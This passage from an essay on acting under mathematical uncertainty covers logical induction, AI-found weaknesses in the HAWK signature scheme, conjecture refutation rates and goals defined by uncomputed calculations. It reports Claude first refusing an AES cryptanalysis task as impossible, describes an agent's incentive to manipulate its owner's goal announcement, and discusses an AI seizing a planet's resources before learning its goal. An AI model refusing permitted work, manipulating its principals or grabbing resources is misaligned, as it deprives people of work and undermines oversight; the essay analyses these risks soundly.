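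An ideal agent with unlimited time would hold these limiting probabilities. But an agent that must name a price on day n needs good prices before the proofs arrive.

### Patterns that run ahead of proof

Suppose an efficient program writes out an endless list of theorems, one for each day. Then the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *provability induction*. The theorems must be easy to write down, but their proofs can be as long as you like.

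The example in "Logical Induction" is a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms do not prove this in general. Running the program on input n proves it for that input, but may take far longer than n days. The prices still come to favour "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, because otherwise a trader could keep buying the cheap shares and waiting for the proofs. "Logical Induction" compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

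Prices also come to reflect logical relations between statements that nobody can yet settle. On day n, the prices for the ten possible values of the digit in place 10^n add up to nearly 1, and the price of "even" is close to the sum of the prices for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The same holds for any such linear relation that an efficient program can list.

Similar results cover programs that may never stop. If an efficient program lists computations that all finish, the day-n price of "computation n finishes" approaches 1 as n grows, however long each computation takes. If the listed computations never finish but the axioms can't prove this, that price need not approach 0. But for any computable time limit, however fast it grows with n, the day-n price of "computation n finishes within the limit" approaches 0.

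### Digits that look random

Provability induction does not help with the parity of digits that no trader can compute. Known methods compute the digit in place n in a number of steps that grows like a power of n, so an efficient program can list true statements about the parity of those digits, and an inductor must price each claim about their parity near 0 or 1 by day n. Nobody knows an efficient method for the digit in place 10^n.

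For such digits, Garrabrant and colleagues define when a list of statements looks random. Consider any efficient rule that gives each day a weight between 0 and 1, where the weights add up to infinity and may depend continuously on the price history. Such a rule picks out certain days, as a trader does when choosing when to buy. The list is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if, for every such rule, the weighted fraction of true statements approaches p. They prove that the price of the nth statement on day n then also approaches p. For statements that a digit is even, p would be 1/2, and for statements that it is a 7, p would be 1/10.

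This condition is stronger than saying that half the digits are even. The trader that holds one unsettled share at a time buys only on certain days, and if the digits on those days were odd, it would lose money at a price of 0.40 even if half of all the digits were even. A proof that pi is normal would not be enough either, because normality concerns all the digits together and does not settle how often the digits at the sparse places 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are even. The theorem's conclusion about prices depends on an assumption about pi that no one has proved.

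An inductor is much slower than its traders, and one that computes for long enough each day could work out the digit in place 10^n. A rule that reads its prices might then infer the digit's parity, in which case the digits would not be pseudorandom for that inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the Ackermann function to choose the digits' positions. It grows so fast that the fourth value in their sequence has too many digits to write out.

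Good prices can also look badly calibrated. For example, a sequence might contain one statement about the parity of a distant digit, then ten copies of a statement about another digit, then a hundred copies of a statement about a third, with each cluster ten times larger than the last. An agent that cannot compute the digits should price each statement at 0.50. But by the end of a cluster, about nine-tenths of all the statements so far come from that cluster, and they are either all true or all false, so the fraction of true statements swings back and forth forever. The general calibration theorem allows for this, since it says that among statements priced near 0.80, the fraction that are true either converges to 0.80 or keeps returning to it. A stronger version of the pseudorandomness theorem also gives the right price of 0.50 for the clusters, by considering only rules that put little weight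 on later statements until earlier results are known.

### Conditioning on a mathematical statement

An inductor's conditional probability of A given B is, as usual, the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. Early prices can be so inconsistent that this ratio exceeds 1. For example, if "A and B" is priced at 0.12 and B at 0.01, the ratio is 12. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap the conditional probability at 1.

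Despite this, conditioning all of an inductor's prices on B gives an inductor for the original axioms with B added. All the theorems about inductors therefore apply to the conditional prices. One can even start with an inductor that has no axioms of arithmetic and condition it on one more axiom each day.

The guarantee is of little use when the axioms refute B. Suppose the agent asks what would follow if a certain digit were even, and the digit is odd. Once the digit is proved odd, the price of "even" goes to 0, and nothing ensures that the ratio of two prices that both approach 0 is sensible. People often answer such questions well. In 1993 a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves without a property called modularity. That answer was still reasonable after the theorem was proved a year later. Garrabrant and colleagues expect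 an inductor's answers to be reasonable while a question is open, but they have no theorem showing this. The lack of a guarantee becomes a serious problem when a predictor's payment depends on a counterlogical, a statement about what would be so if a mathematical truth were false.

### Prices for statements about prices

An inductor's prices are the output of a computation, so a statement of arithmetic can be about them. This risks paradox. For example, a statement could be true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.50. A share in it would then be worth $1 if that price is below 0.50 and nothing otherwise.

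For a series of such statements, one for each day, the price on day n approaches 0.50, or 0.80 if the threshold is 0.80. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a friend with an extremely precise brain scanner who asks how likely it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become sure that you will, your confidence ought to fall, and if you become sure that you won't, it ought to rise. The inductor's price ends up so close to the threshold that no trader can predict which side it will fall on. Continuity matters most here, because a trader that could switch from buying to selling at exactly 0.50 would leave no price at which the market balances.

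An inductor's beliefs about its own prices become accurate for ordinary statements. As n grows, the price of the claim that the nth statement's day-n price is between 0.30 and 0.40 approaches 1 if that day-n price is clearly inside the range, and 0 if it is clearly outside.

An inductor's current prices also come to match the prices it expects later. Suppose our agent prices the claim that a digit is even at 0.50 today. It may know that a proof will move the price to 0 or 1, but it considers the two outcomes equally likely. If it expected the later price to average 0.70, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later, so today's price would already be close to 0.70.

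A related theorem concerns *self-trust*. An inductor's current probability for a statement, conditional on its later price for that statement being above 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if its current unconditional probability is low. The theorem uses a gradual threshold because a paradoxical statement can be false precisely when its later price is high. Self-trust means that the inductor treats its later prices as a better guide to the truth than its current ones. Whether an agent should always act on those later prices is a separate question, which arises when a predictor rewards the agent for keeping to an earlier policy.

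### How little the guarantees promise about any one day

All these results describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor is still an inductor after one replaces its prices on any finite number of days with any others. It could, for example, price every statement at 0 for the first million days. The digit in place 10^100 comes up on day 100, so an inductor may put a price of 0.99 on that digit being even without violating the criterion. The theory therefore guarantees nothing to Savage's bettor, who has only one digit to bet on.

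The algorithm limits how much each trader can make, but only very weakly. The firm gains at most $1 and its other traders lose at most $2, so the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. If the digit buyer were hundredth in the list, its $1 copy could gain nearly 10^31 dollars, buying at ten cents a share, before reaching this limit. The order of the list is arbitrary, and moving a useful trader nearer the front improves the early prices.

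No better design can provide a general deadline. Suppose one could compute, for any statement, a day by which its price must rise above 0.99 and stay there if the statement is a theorem, and a similar day for every level closer to 1. One could then search for a proof of the statement while watching its price. Either a proof would turn up, or the price would miss a deadline, which would mean that no proof exists. This procedure would decide which statements are theorems of arithmetic, which no algorithm can do.

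The algorithm is also too slow to use. Each day it searches through lists of prices by brute force and checks every relevant combination of truth values, for a growing number of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. No computer can run Solomonoff's theory exactly, but it shares its basic idea with practical methods that combine many experts and give more weight to the accurate ones. One could try using a small set of fast traders in a narrow field of mathematics and looking for approximately stable prices, though in 2016 this was an untested suggestion.

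The algorithm also can't be directed to work on a particular question. It doesn't put more computation into a digit when money depends on it, and it doesn't weigh whether a calculation is worth the effort. It provides the probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 that Savage needed, but doesn't answer his question about how to account for the effort of thinking.

The loss of Gaifman's property affects beliefs about general laws. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, an inductor for it eventually assigns a price near 1 to the claim that no proof of a given length derives a contradiction from the axioms. But its price for the general claim that the axioms are consistent stays below 1, because the axioms cannot prove it. This matters less for the digits, since a finite calculation settles each one.

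In the comments under Yuan's essay, the philosopher David Corfield raised a different doubt, asking whether the theory captures the way mathematicians often believe a conjecture because it resembles something they have already proved. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of its authors, replied that it does if an efficient program can list two series of statements whose truth values usually match. An inductor's prices for one series will then come to reflect its prices for the other. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies could take this form. Benson-Tilsen's reply explains how an inductor can exploit analogies, but not how a person finds one. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge a related weakness, that the way their algorithm revises its probabilities is not very transparent, and say that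 a more principled account may be possible.

The best argument for the criterion is how much follows from it. Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning about mathematics. They designed their algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, which are two of the seventeen, and ten more followed. The ordinary Dutch book argument supports the rules of probability similarly, by deriving many rules from one requirement. This parallel gives some reason to think the criterion describes good reasoning in the long run, but it does little to justify trusting the price of any particular digit.

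### Pricing what another program will do

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using logical induction when one program must deal with another whose code it can read. The example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, and no opponent can take advantage of a FairBot. But FairBot defects against an opponent that will very probably cooperate, just as it does against one that certainly won't, because it can't prove cooperation in either case.

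Levine proposes that an agent could instead price the statement "this opponent cooperates" as a logical inductor would, and revise the price as more theorems are proved. This would give the agent a degree of confidence to act on before a proof exists. But a meeting with one unfamiliar opponent involves only one such statement, like a bet on one digit. The theorems about logical induction help only when the agent faces a long series of opponents that an efficient program could list.

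## Cryptography and famous conjectures: stakes that rest on unproved mathematics

The third case is already part of ordinary life. Whenever a phone checks that an update really comes from its maker, the phone's owner is staking something on an unproved mathematical statement. The check uses a *digital signature*, a number that only the holder of a secret key can easily produce but that anyone can verify with the matching public key. The secret key can be computed from the public one, so a forger with unlimited time would always succeed. The owner is betting that no method of computing it is fast enough to be useful to a forger.

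Someone who bets that no fast way to forge signatures exists may be wrong for decades, but the error does no harm until somebody finds the method. A wrong bet on a digit of pi, by contrast, loses money as soon as someone computes the digit.

### HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme meant to withstand attack by quantum computers. Its designers include researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). They entered it in a competition for new signature standards that the US agency NIST opened in 2022, and it survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

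On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a weakness in HAWK. The model worked mostly on its own, alongside one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Finding the weakness, developing it into an attack and checking the result took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June. They withdrew it the day after the announcement, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

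The attack roughly halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest keys, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38. On a machine that performs a billion such steps a second, this reduces the time from almost 600 years to less than five minutes. Larger keys are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the original level of security but sacrifice much of what made HAWK attractive. The attack caused no financial losses because the scheme had not been deployed.

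### A user's expected loss, before and after

Suppose a firm had been planning to sign its contracts with HAWK. It expects to save $200,000 compared with a scheme it regards as safe, and a forged contract would cost it $5 million. HAWK is then worth using as long as the chance of a forgery is below 4%.

Before the news, the firm might have estimated that chance from the expert review. Suppose one new scheme in five has a serious weakness, and two years of review uncover four out of five such weaknesses. Of 100 schemes, 80 are sound, 16 fail the review, and 4 pass despite being weak. A scheme that passes therefore has a 4/84 chance of being weak, or just under 5%. If a thief would find such a weakness and exploit it against the firm one time in five, the chance of a forgery is just under 1% and the expected loss is about $48,000. Choosing HAWK still leaves the firm about $152,000 ahead in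 expectation. The calculation was not a mistake just because the weakness was there all along, any more than a bet at good odds is a mistake just because it loses.

After the news, a firm using the smallest keys has to assume that a competent thief could forge its contracts. Even if it estimates the chance of forgery at only 50%, its expected loss is $2.5 million, so it should drop HAWK.

The news also matters to a firm that uses a different scheme with the same review history. According to Anthropic, the attack does not affect the other candidates in the competition. But the attack is evidence that reviewers miss more than the firm had assumed, and that a thief with a capable model might find what they missed. If review catches only two weaknesses in five, 12 of the 92 schemes that pass are weak, or 13%. If the thief's chance of finding and exploiting a weakness also doubles, to two in five,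 the chance of a forgery rises to 5.2% and the expected loss to $261,000. That is more than the scheme saves, so the firm should switch, even though nobody has found anything wrong with its scheme. One discovery is weak evidence for so large a revision, but Anthropic also reports better attacks on simplified versions of several other ciphers, which makes some revision reasonable.

On its original figures, the firm would have paid up to about $38,000 for a search certain to reveal any weakness. This limit comes from the same rule used to work out how much Savage's bettor should spend on computing a digit. Anthropic's search cost more than this limit, but three such firms could have afforded it together, which is one argument for reviewing a proposed standard in public before anyone depends on it.

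### Two assumptions that had lasted for decades

It is natural to trust a conjecture more the longer it goes unrefuted. Two long-standing conjectures concerned the speed of algorithms. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network, and the classical methods take about n³ steps. After decades of work, researchers had found only speed-ups too small to change either exponent. The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses were that no algorithm could lower these exponents.

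The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses are both false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the running-time exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, respectively, for whole numbers of reasonable size. Claude discovered the algorithm behind both results, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean.

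People had good reasons to believe the hypotheses. Many able researchers had tried to beat the textbook methods. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, for example, had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. Proofs also showed that certain restricted kinds of algorithm could not do better, although the new algorithms are not of those kinds.

The most impressive evidence came from *reductions*, which turn a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another. Researchers had shown that a substantially faster algorithm for any of dozens of problems, such as computing a network's radius, would give one for shortest paths, and vice versa. Each failure to speed up one of these problems therefore seemed to support the hypothesis about all of them. Both 3SUM and shortest paths also reduce to a problem about finding triangles in sparse networks, which many considered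 one of the most reliably hard in the field. The new algorithm solves a lopsided version of that triangle problem, and the reductions, which researchers had built as evidence of hardness, turn it into faster algorithms for all the problems connected to it.

It is easy to overcount failed attempts on equivalent problems as evidence that the problems are hard. Suppose someone was 95% sure that each of ten equivalent problems was hard. If they treated the ten as independent, they would put the chance of being wrong about all of them at about one in ten trillion. Because the problems are equivalent, the chance is 5%. Attempts on different problems did add some evidence, since they brought in people with different backgrounds, but the same missing idea could explain all the failures.

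The refutation also weakened the case for claims it did not disprove. Researchers had thought it hard to tell whether three of n points in a plane lie on a line, because a fast method would have given a fast method for 3SUM. That argument no longer works, but nobody has a substantially faster method for the points, so the question is now open. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no algorithm for deciding whether a logical formula can be made true is substantially faster than trying every combination of truth values, still stands. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that even before the refutation, researchers knew fast ways to solve 3SUM and shortest paths in more powerful models of computation, such as one in which the algorithm only has to check a proof of the answer. They know of nothing as good for logical formulas. A careful bettor could therefore have been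 less confident in the 3SUM hypothesis than in the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The refutation has made little practical difference so far. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, and the input would need about 10^376 numbers before it saved half. These figures ignore the new algorithm's fixed overhead, which is enormous. Someone whose business depended on 3SUM being slow for a billion numbers has lost nothing so far, although the hypothesis they might have cited is false. Similarly, the claim that no better attack existed on the larger HAWK keys was wrong, but the claim that attacking them is infeasible still holds. An agent with money at stake should assign a probability to the claim that determines its payoff, which is often weaker than the famous conjecture.

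### How often conjectures turn out false

Someone who has to assign a probability to an unproved statement, and knows little else about it, might start from how often such statements turn out to be false. Until recently, there were few new cases to count. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

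A batch of results that OpenAI released in October 2026 gives a similar figure. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company's model tried about 4,000 problems and solved or made progress on 372. Of these results, 78 (21%) were counterexamples.

The 21% reported by Leech and colleagues does not measure how often conjectures are false. It leaves out some false conjectures because they grouped general disproofs with proofs, and a conjecture can be disproved without a counterexample, as the 3SUM hypothesis was by an algorithm. Other open problems are questions to which nobody had conjectured an answer, so they should not be counted when calculating how often conjectures are false.

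The rate also depends heavily on which conjectures one counts. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 recent mathematics papers at random, took one conjecture from each, and gave it to up to three GPT models, moving to a stronger model each time one failed. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55. By this count, 56% of the resolved conjectures were false. Of the proposals, 84% passed a check by fresh copies of the models.

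Some of those refutations give little evidence about what the mathematicians believed. One counterexample was a network with a single point, and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. The mathematicians probably meant to exclude such cases and forgot to say so. Of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed the check, about 60% were objects on a specialist's standard list of things to try. If a conjecture has been in print for fifty years, specialists have usually tried that list without finding a counterexample.

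The conjectures that get resolved first are also a biased sample. In the first round of the experiment, counterexamples outnumbered proofs by 49 to 33. In the third, which covered only conjectures the earlier rounds had left unresolved, proofs outnumbered counterexamples by 11 to 6. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an early count can overstate how many conjectures are false. No model resolved 75 of the 200 conjectures, so even if every proposed resolution is correct, the share that are false as written could be anywhere from 35% to 72.5%.

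Old and famous conjectures sometimes turn out to be false. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry that had been open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) dates to 1939 and which Jenne and colleagues list among the disproofs. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* recounts an announcement later that month that the Maxwell conjecture was false after 153 years. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, turned out to be true. A list of memorable failures cannot show how often old conjectures fail.

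The counts still make it hard to defend a probability of 99.9% for a conjecture solely on the grounds that it is well known and nobody has refuted it. They also give a rough starting probability for a statement that resembles the ones counted, which an agent can then adjust for partial results, numerical checks and links to other mathematics. They are a poor guide to the security of a signature scheme, because a claim that the best attack takes 2^64 steps fails if anyone finds any improvement, which makes it much more exposed to refutation than a typical conjecture about numbers or shapes.

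### How well stated probabilities match results

An agent could also ask a language model for a probability. Judging how far to trust the answer requires a record of the model's past probabilities and the outcomes. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) provides such a record for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies shapes with the tools of calculus, and for each it gave a probability of at least 50% that it would find a proof or a counterexample. It tried to resolve them over the next three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated.

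The model's probabilities for the remaining 87 implied that it would solve about 54. It solved 9.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the average of (stated probability − result)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. The model scored 0.351. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and saying 10% every time about 0.09. The model had chosen the problems itself, but this does not excuse its score. If its 70% claims normally came true 70% of the time, they should also have done so on problems it picked because of those claims.

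The model's ranking of the problems was still useful. In about 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the model had given the solved one the higher probability. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). An agent with a limited budget would do well to attempt problems in the model's order but ignore the probabilities themselves. Khaitan and colleagues attribute much of the overconfidence to the model mistaking a plausible first step for most of a proof. On the problem that it rated at 90%, the model reduced the conjecture to some inequalities that it could not prove.

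Models can also err in the other direction. When Anthropic asked Claude to improve on known attacks against AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, Claude at first declined to try, saying that improvement was impossible. After a few messages of encouragement, it worked for three days and found a way to speed up the best attack on a simplified version of the cipher by a factor of at least 200, though the full cipher is unaffected. This is one anecdote against 87 scored forecasts, but it suggests that a model that calls an attack impossible may be relying more on the cipher's reputation than on any analysis of it.

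Neither case measures how well a model judges whether a mathematical statement is true. A model could be 99% sure that a conjecture is true and rightly give itself a 1% chance of proving it. There are few measurements of how well models or people judge the truth of open conjectures. Khaitan and colleagues remark, without giving figures, that mathematicians also misjudge which problems they can solve and often spend years on one without result.

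### Markets in proofs

A betting market could pool what many people and programs know about a conjecture. *Payment Channels with Proofs* (2025) describes how one might work, using cryptocurrency payments that depend on a proof. Alice bets 50 coins that Bob will not have a proof of a statement by a certain date, and Bob bets 10 coins that he will. The stakes imply a probability of 10/60, or one in six. If Charlie is willing to bet 50 coins that he will have a proof by then, Alice prefers to bet with him, and the implied probability rises to one half. If Daria has secretly found a proof, she will want to bet as much as she can, which pushes the implied probability towards 1. Alice should therefore be wary of anyone eager to take her bet, just as a bettor should be wary of a bookmaker who may have computed the digit.

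Published results from such markets are scarce, so their accuracy on conjectures is largely untested. Their prices also estimate the chance that someone will have a proof by a deadline. This is close to what a firm choosing a signature scheme needs, because an attack that nobody finds until the firm's contracts have expired will cost it nothing.

A deadline makes a market less informative about whether a conjecture is true. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 for a proof within the year costs 10 cents, and one that pays $1 for a disproof costs 5 cents. These prices imply a two-thirds probability that the conjecture is true if someone settles it this year. They don't indicate the probability in the other 85% of cases, where nobody settles it, and that may be quite different if counterexamples tend to turn up sooner than proofs. Removing the deadline would not help much, because ticket holders might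 never be paid, and people who put money into a market usually want it back. A trader in a logical inductor, by contrast, can count the value of shares that no proof ever settles.

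## A goal defined by a calculation nobody has finished

In the first three cases, the agent knew its goal but not what its acts would bring about, because that depended on unknown mathematics. In the fourth case, the goal itself depends on unknown mathematics, as it did for the trustee who had to build a hospital or a library depending on a digit of pi. Several researchers have proposed deliberately giving an AI such a goal, defined by an enormous hypothetical calculation instead of a digit.

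### Paperclips or staples

Suppose an agent owns 100 units of steel, and each unit can make one paperclip or one staple. The agent values only paperclips if a certain distant digit of pi is odd and only staples if it is even. It assigns a probability of one half to each possibility.

If value is the number of useful items, every way of dividing the steel has the same expected value, because turning x units into paperclips and the rest into staples gives x/2 + (100 − x)/2 = 50. If computing the digit uses c units of steel, the agent can then turn the remaining 100 − c into the right product, so computing the digit first has a higher expected value when c is below 50.

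Now suppose value is the square root of the number of useful items, so that each extra item adds less than the one before. Making only paperclips gives √100 = 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 5. An even split gives √50, about 7.07, whichever parity is true. Computing first gives √(100 − c), which again beats the best alternative when c is below 50. If the agent could not divide the steel, its only alternative to computing would be to gamble, and computing would be better when c is below 75.

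The most each agent would spend to be certain is the same only because "odd" and "even" are equally likely. If a shortcut makes "odd" 90% likely, the first agent makes only paperclips, expects a value of 90, and would spend at most 10 units to be certain. The second still turns about one unit into staples, expects a value of 9.06, and would spend up to 18 units.

Updateful and updateless agents act the same way here. Both make paperclips when they learn the digit is odd and staples when they learn it is even. This is because the value of a policy is the sum of two independent terms, as with the two coins in the drawer. One term is half the value of the paperclips made if the digit is odd, and the other is half the value of the staples made if it is even. The terms would no longer be independent if a second agent's output depended on what this agent would do, as in the later bargain between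 a paperclip maker and a staple maker.

Vladimir Nesov, one of the inventors of updateless theories, remarked in a comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* that resolving logical uncertainty "essentially resolves uncertainty about agent's utility definition". An updateless agent usually starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds, and it learns from an observation only where in the collection it is. A mathematical discovery can reveal something about the collection itself, and so change what every policy is worth. Nesov's remark is literally true of the steel agent, which learns nothing about steel by calculating the digit but does learn which utility function it has.

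An agent that learns its goal from people can have a reason to influence what they tell it. Suppose its owner will announce tomorrow which product matters, and one unit of steel makes two staples but only one paperclip. The agent can expect a higher score if the owner says "staples", so it has a reason to influence the announcement. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out when this problem arises for some types of agent and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. The steel agent doesn't have this problem because it can't change a digit of pi. It could rig its calculator to print an even digit, but it would only mislead itself, since its utility depends on the digit and not on the printout.

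### The exchange rate between possible goals

So far, a paperclip has been worth one if paperclips matter, and a staple has been worth one if staples matter. Suppose the agent's designer raises the staple's value to two. If value is proportional to output, the agent should now turn all its steel into staples, for an average of 100, compared with 50 for paperclips. Computing first averages 1.5 × (100 − c), so it is better only when c is below about 33. If the ratio is ten to one, the limit falls to about 9, because the agent loses little by making staples without checking. If value is instead proportional to the square root of output and the ratio is two to one, the best division is 20 paperclips and 80 staples.

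Once the agent knows that the digit is odd, it makes only paperclips, whether a staple would have been worth two paperclips or a thousand, because multiplying a whole utility function by a positive number doesn't change which act is best. This holds for the updateless agent too, since it can maximize the "odd" term without considering the other. Adding a fixed bonus to every outcome in the even case never affects what the steel agent does, because it can't make the digit even. But an agent that could influence its owner's announcement would have a reason to do so if it were given the same bonus.

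Someone has to choose the exchange rate between the goals. One rule rescales each goal so that its worst attainable outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1, but the resulting rate depends on what is attainable. If there is enough steel for 100 paperclips or 200 staples, each of those totals scores 1, so a staple is worth half a paperclip. A better stapling machine would make each staple worth less, although nothing about staples has changed. The rule also gives a goal that hardly distinguishes between outcomes the same weight as one that distinguishes between them sharply. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* raised the same problem about an offer of 10^10 units of one agent's utility or 10^20 of another's, and asked what scale the units were on.

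### A person, a computer and a number

The online reference entry *Indirect normativity* describes an approach that specifies an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gives the idea a precise mathematical definition.

The definition starts with recordings of a particular person's brain and a brute-force search for a model, H, that explains them. It then connects H to an idealized computer, T, with unlimited memory and time. T is a mathematical object, like a Turing machine, so nobody has to build it. The simulated person can run any program on T, think for as long as they like, and recruit help by simulating other people. They finally output a number, U, and the AI's goal is to make U as large as possible.

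The AI can sensibly try to increase U, even though U is the result of a fixed calculation, because U depends on what the AI chooses. The person can use T to simulate worlds like ours, with the AI in them, and base the number on what the AI does there. The AI's choice is also the result of a computation.

Christiano presented this as the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. *What is ambitious value learning?* classes it as an attempt to define the behaviour we want rather than compute it. Such a definition can be hopelessly impractical to run as long as it settles the answer in principle, so the AI is in the same position as the steel agent before it knows the digit.

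Because the person outputs the number itself, they also determine how much is at stake under each conclusion they might reach, relative to the others. Suppose the AI thinks the person's reflection is equally likely to reach either of two conclusions. In one, the person would score a certain future at 0.9 and its rival at 0.1. In the other, they would prefer the rival, but only by 0.51 to 0.49. The first difference is forty times as large as the second, so until the AI learns which conclusion the person would reach, it should work towards the first future.

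### Acting on guesses about the number

Nobody can run the calculation, but Christiano argues that the AI needs only well-founded beliefs about the result. People already suspect that someone with unlimited time to reflect would give a low score to a future full of torture. An AI that can follow any human reasoning would suspect this too, and would avoid torture long before it could compute U.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* formally models this kind of guessing. In the model, an imaginary fair coin toss labels each mathematical statement true or false. If the labels contain a contradiction that takes at most D symbols to write out, all the coins are tossed again, until no such contradiction remains. The probability of a statement at "depth of analysis" D is the chance that it ends up labelled true. Kosoy treats the utility U as a number between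 0 and 1 and calculates its expected value by adding up the probabilities that its binary digits are 1, weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The value of an act is the expected U given the statement that the agent's program outputs that act.

Suppose short proofs show that the first binary digit of U is 1 if the agent preserves a forest and 0 if it burns the forest down, while each later digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Preserving the forest then has an expected utility of 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75, and burning it has 0.25. The agent can choose correctly knowing only the first digit of U for each action.

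The model has weaknesses as a way of guessing. It assigns a probability of exactly one half to any statement longer than D symbols, even if the statement fits an obvious pattern that a logical inductor would learn to exploit. The value of an act also makes sense only while the analysis is too shallow to prove that the agent won't choose that act. Commenters disputed whether the probabilities of statements left undecided by the axioms converge as D grows. Kosoy replied that this doesn't matter as long as the utility is computable.

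A sharper objection appears in the debate under *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary of his proposal. Suppose the definition of H contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain recordings, a short code that is easy to compute from the recordings but practically impossible to reverse. The definition then has to recover the recordings by trying every possibility, which a calculation with unlimited resources can do. U is the same number as before, and we can still say that torture would probably score badly. But an AI that has only the formula can't draw that conclusion, so it evidently can't follow all the reasoning we can.

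Christiano replied that the AI could rely on people's understanding of one another, or ask them. His critic doubted that this would work, because the AI would first need a usable model of a human being, and nobody knows how to put a question about torture in formal terms. So a formula can define a goal completely while giving the AI almost no help in guessing what the goal is. Most of the help has to come from evidence about the world, such as evidence that a certain person sat in a scanner and that engineers copied the resulting file into the AI. Christiano called the AI's inferences from its surroundings to the mathematics "the sketchy part".

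### An AI that does not yet know what it wants

At even odds, the steel agent will spend almost half its resources to find out what to make. By the same arithmetic, an AI that has a planet's resources and no idea what its goal is could convert a large part of the planet into computers. Participants in the 2012 debate called such a system an "eventually-Friendly AI", meaning that it has the right goal but may do great damage before it finds out what that goal is.

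One participant replied that an AI able to work out that it should take over the world could probably also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. But taking resources requires much less knowledge than leaving people unharmed. The agent can see that more steel is useful without knowing anything about the digit, because steel helps make both paperclips and staples. Leaving people unharmed requires at least a rough guess about U, so the early guesses have to be good enough to restrain the AI before its power makes mistakes irreversible. The same participant worried more that an AI with realistic computing power would learn too little about U to do anything at all.

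Other objections concern the simulated person. Someone shut up alone for a hundred years to answer a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill and answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would begin by making a pleasant environment and some company. Critics thought this created new problems, because one person would have to found a stable society while keeping their own values from drifting, and could simulate endless pleasures instead of finishing the job. Christiano conceded that the person's values might also drift because, on finding an infinitely powerful computer, they would realize they were hypothetical and might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. If people's considered values turn out to be largely selfish, the simulated person might direct the AI to serve the simulation instead of us.

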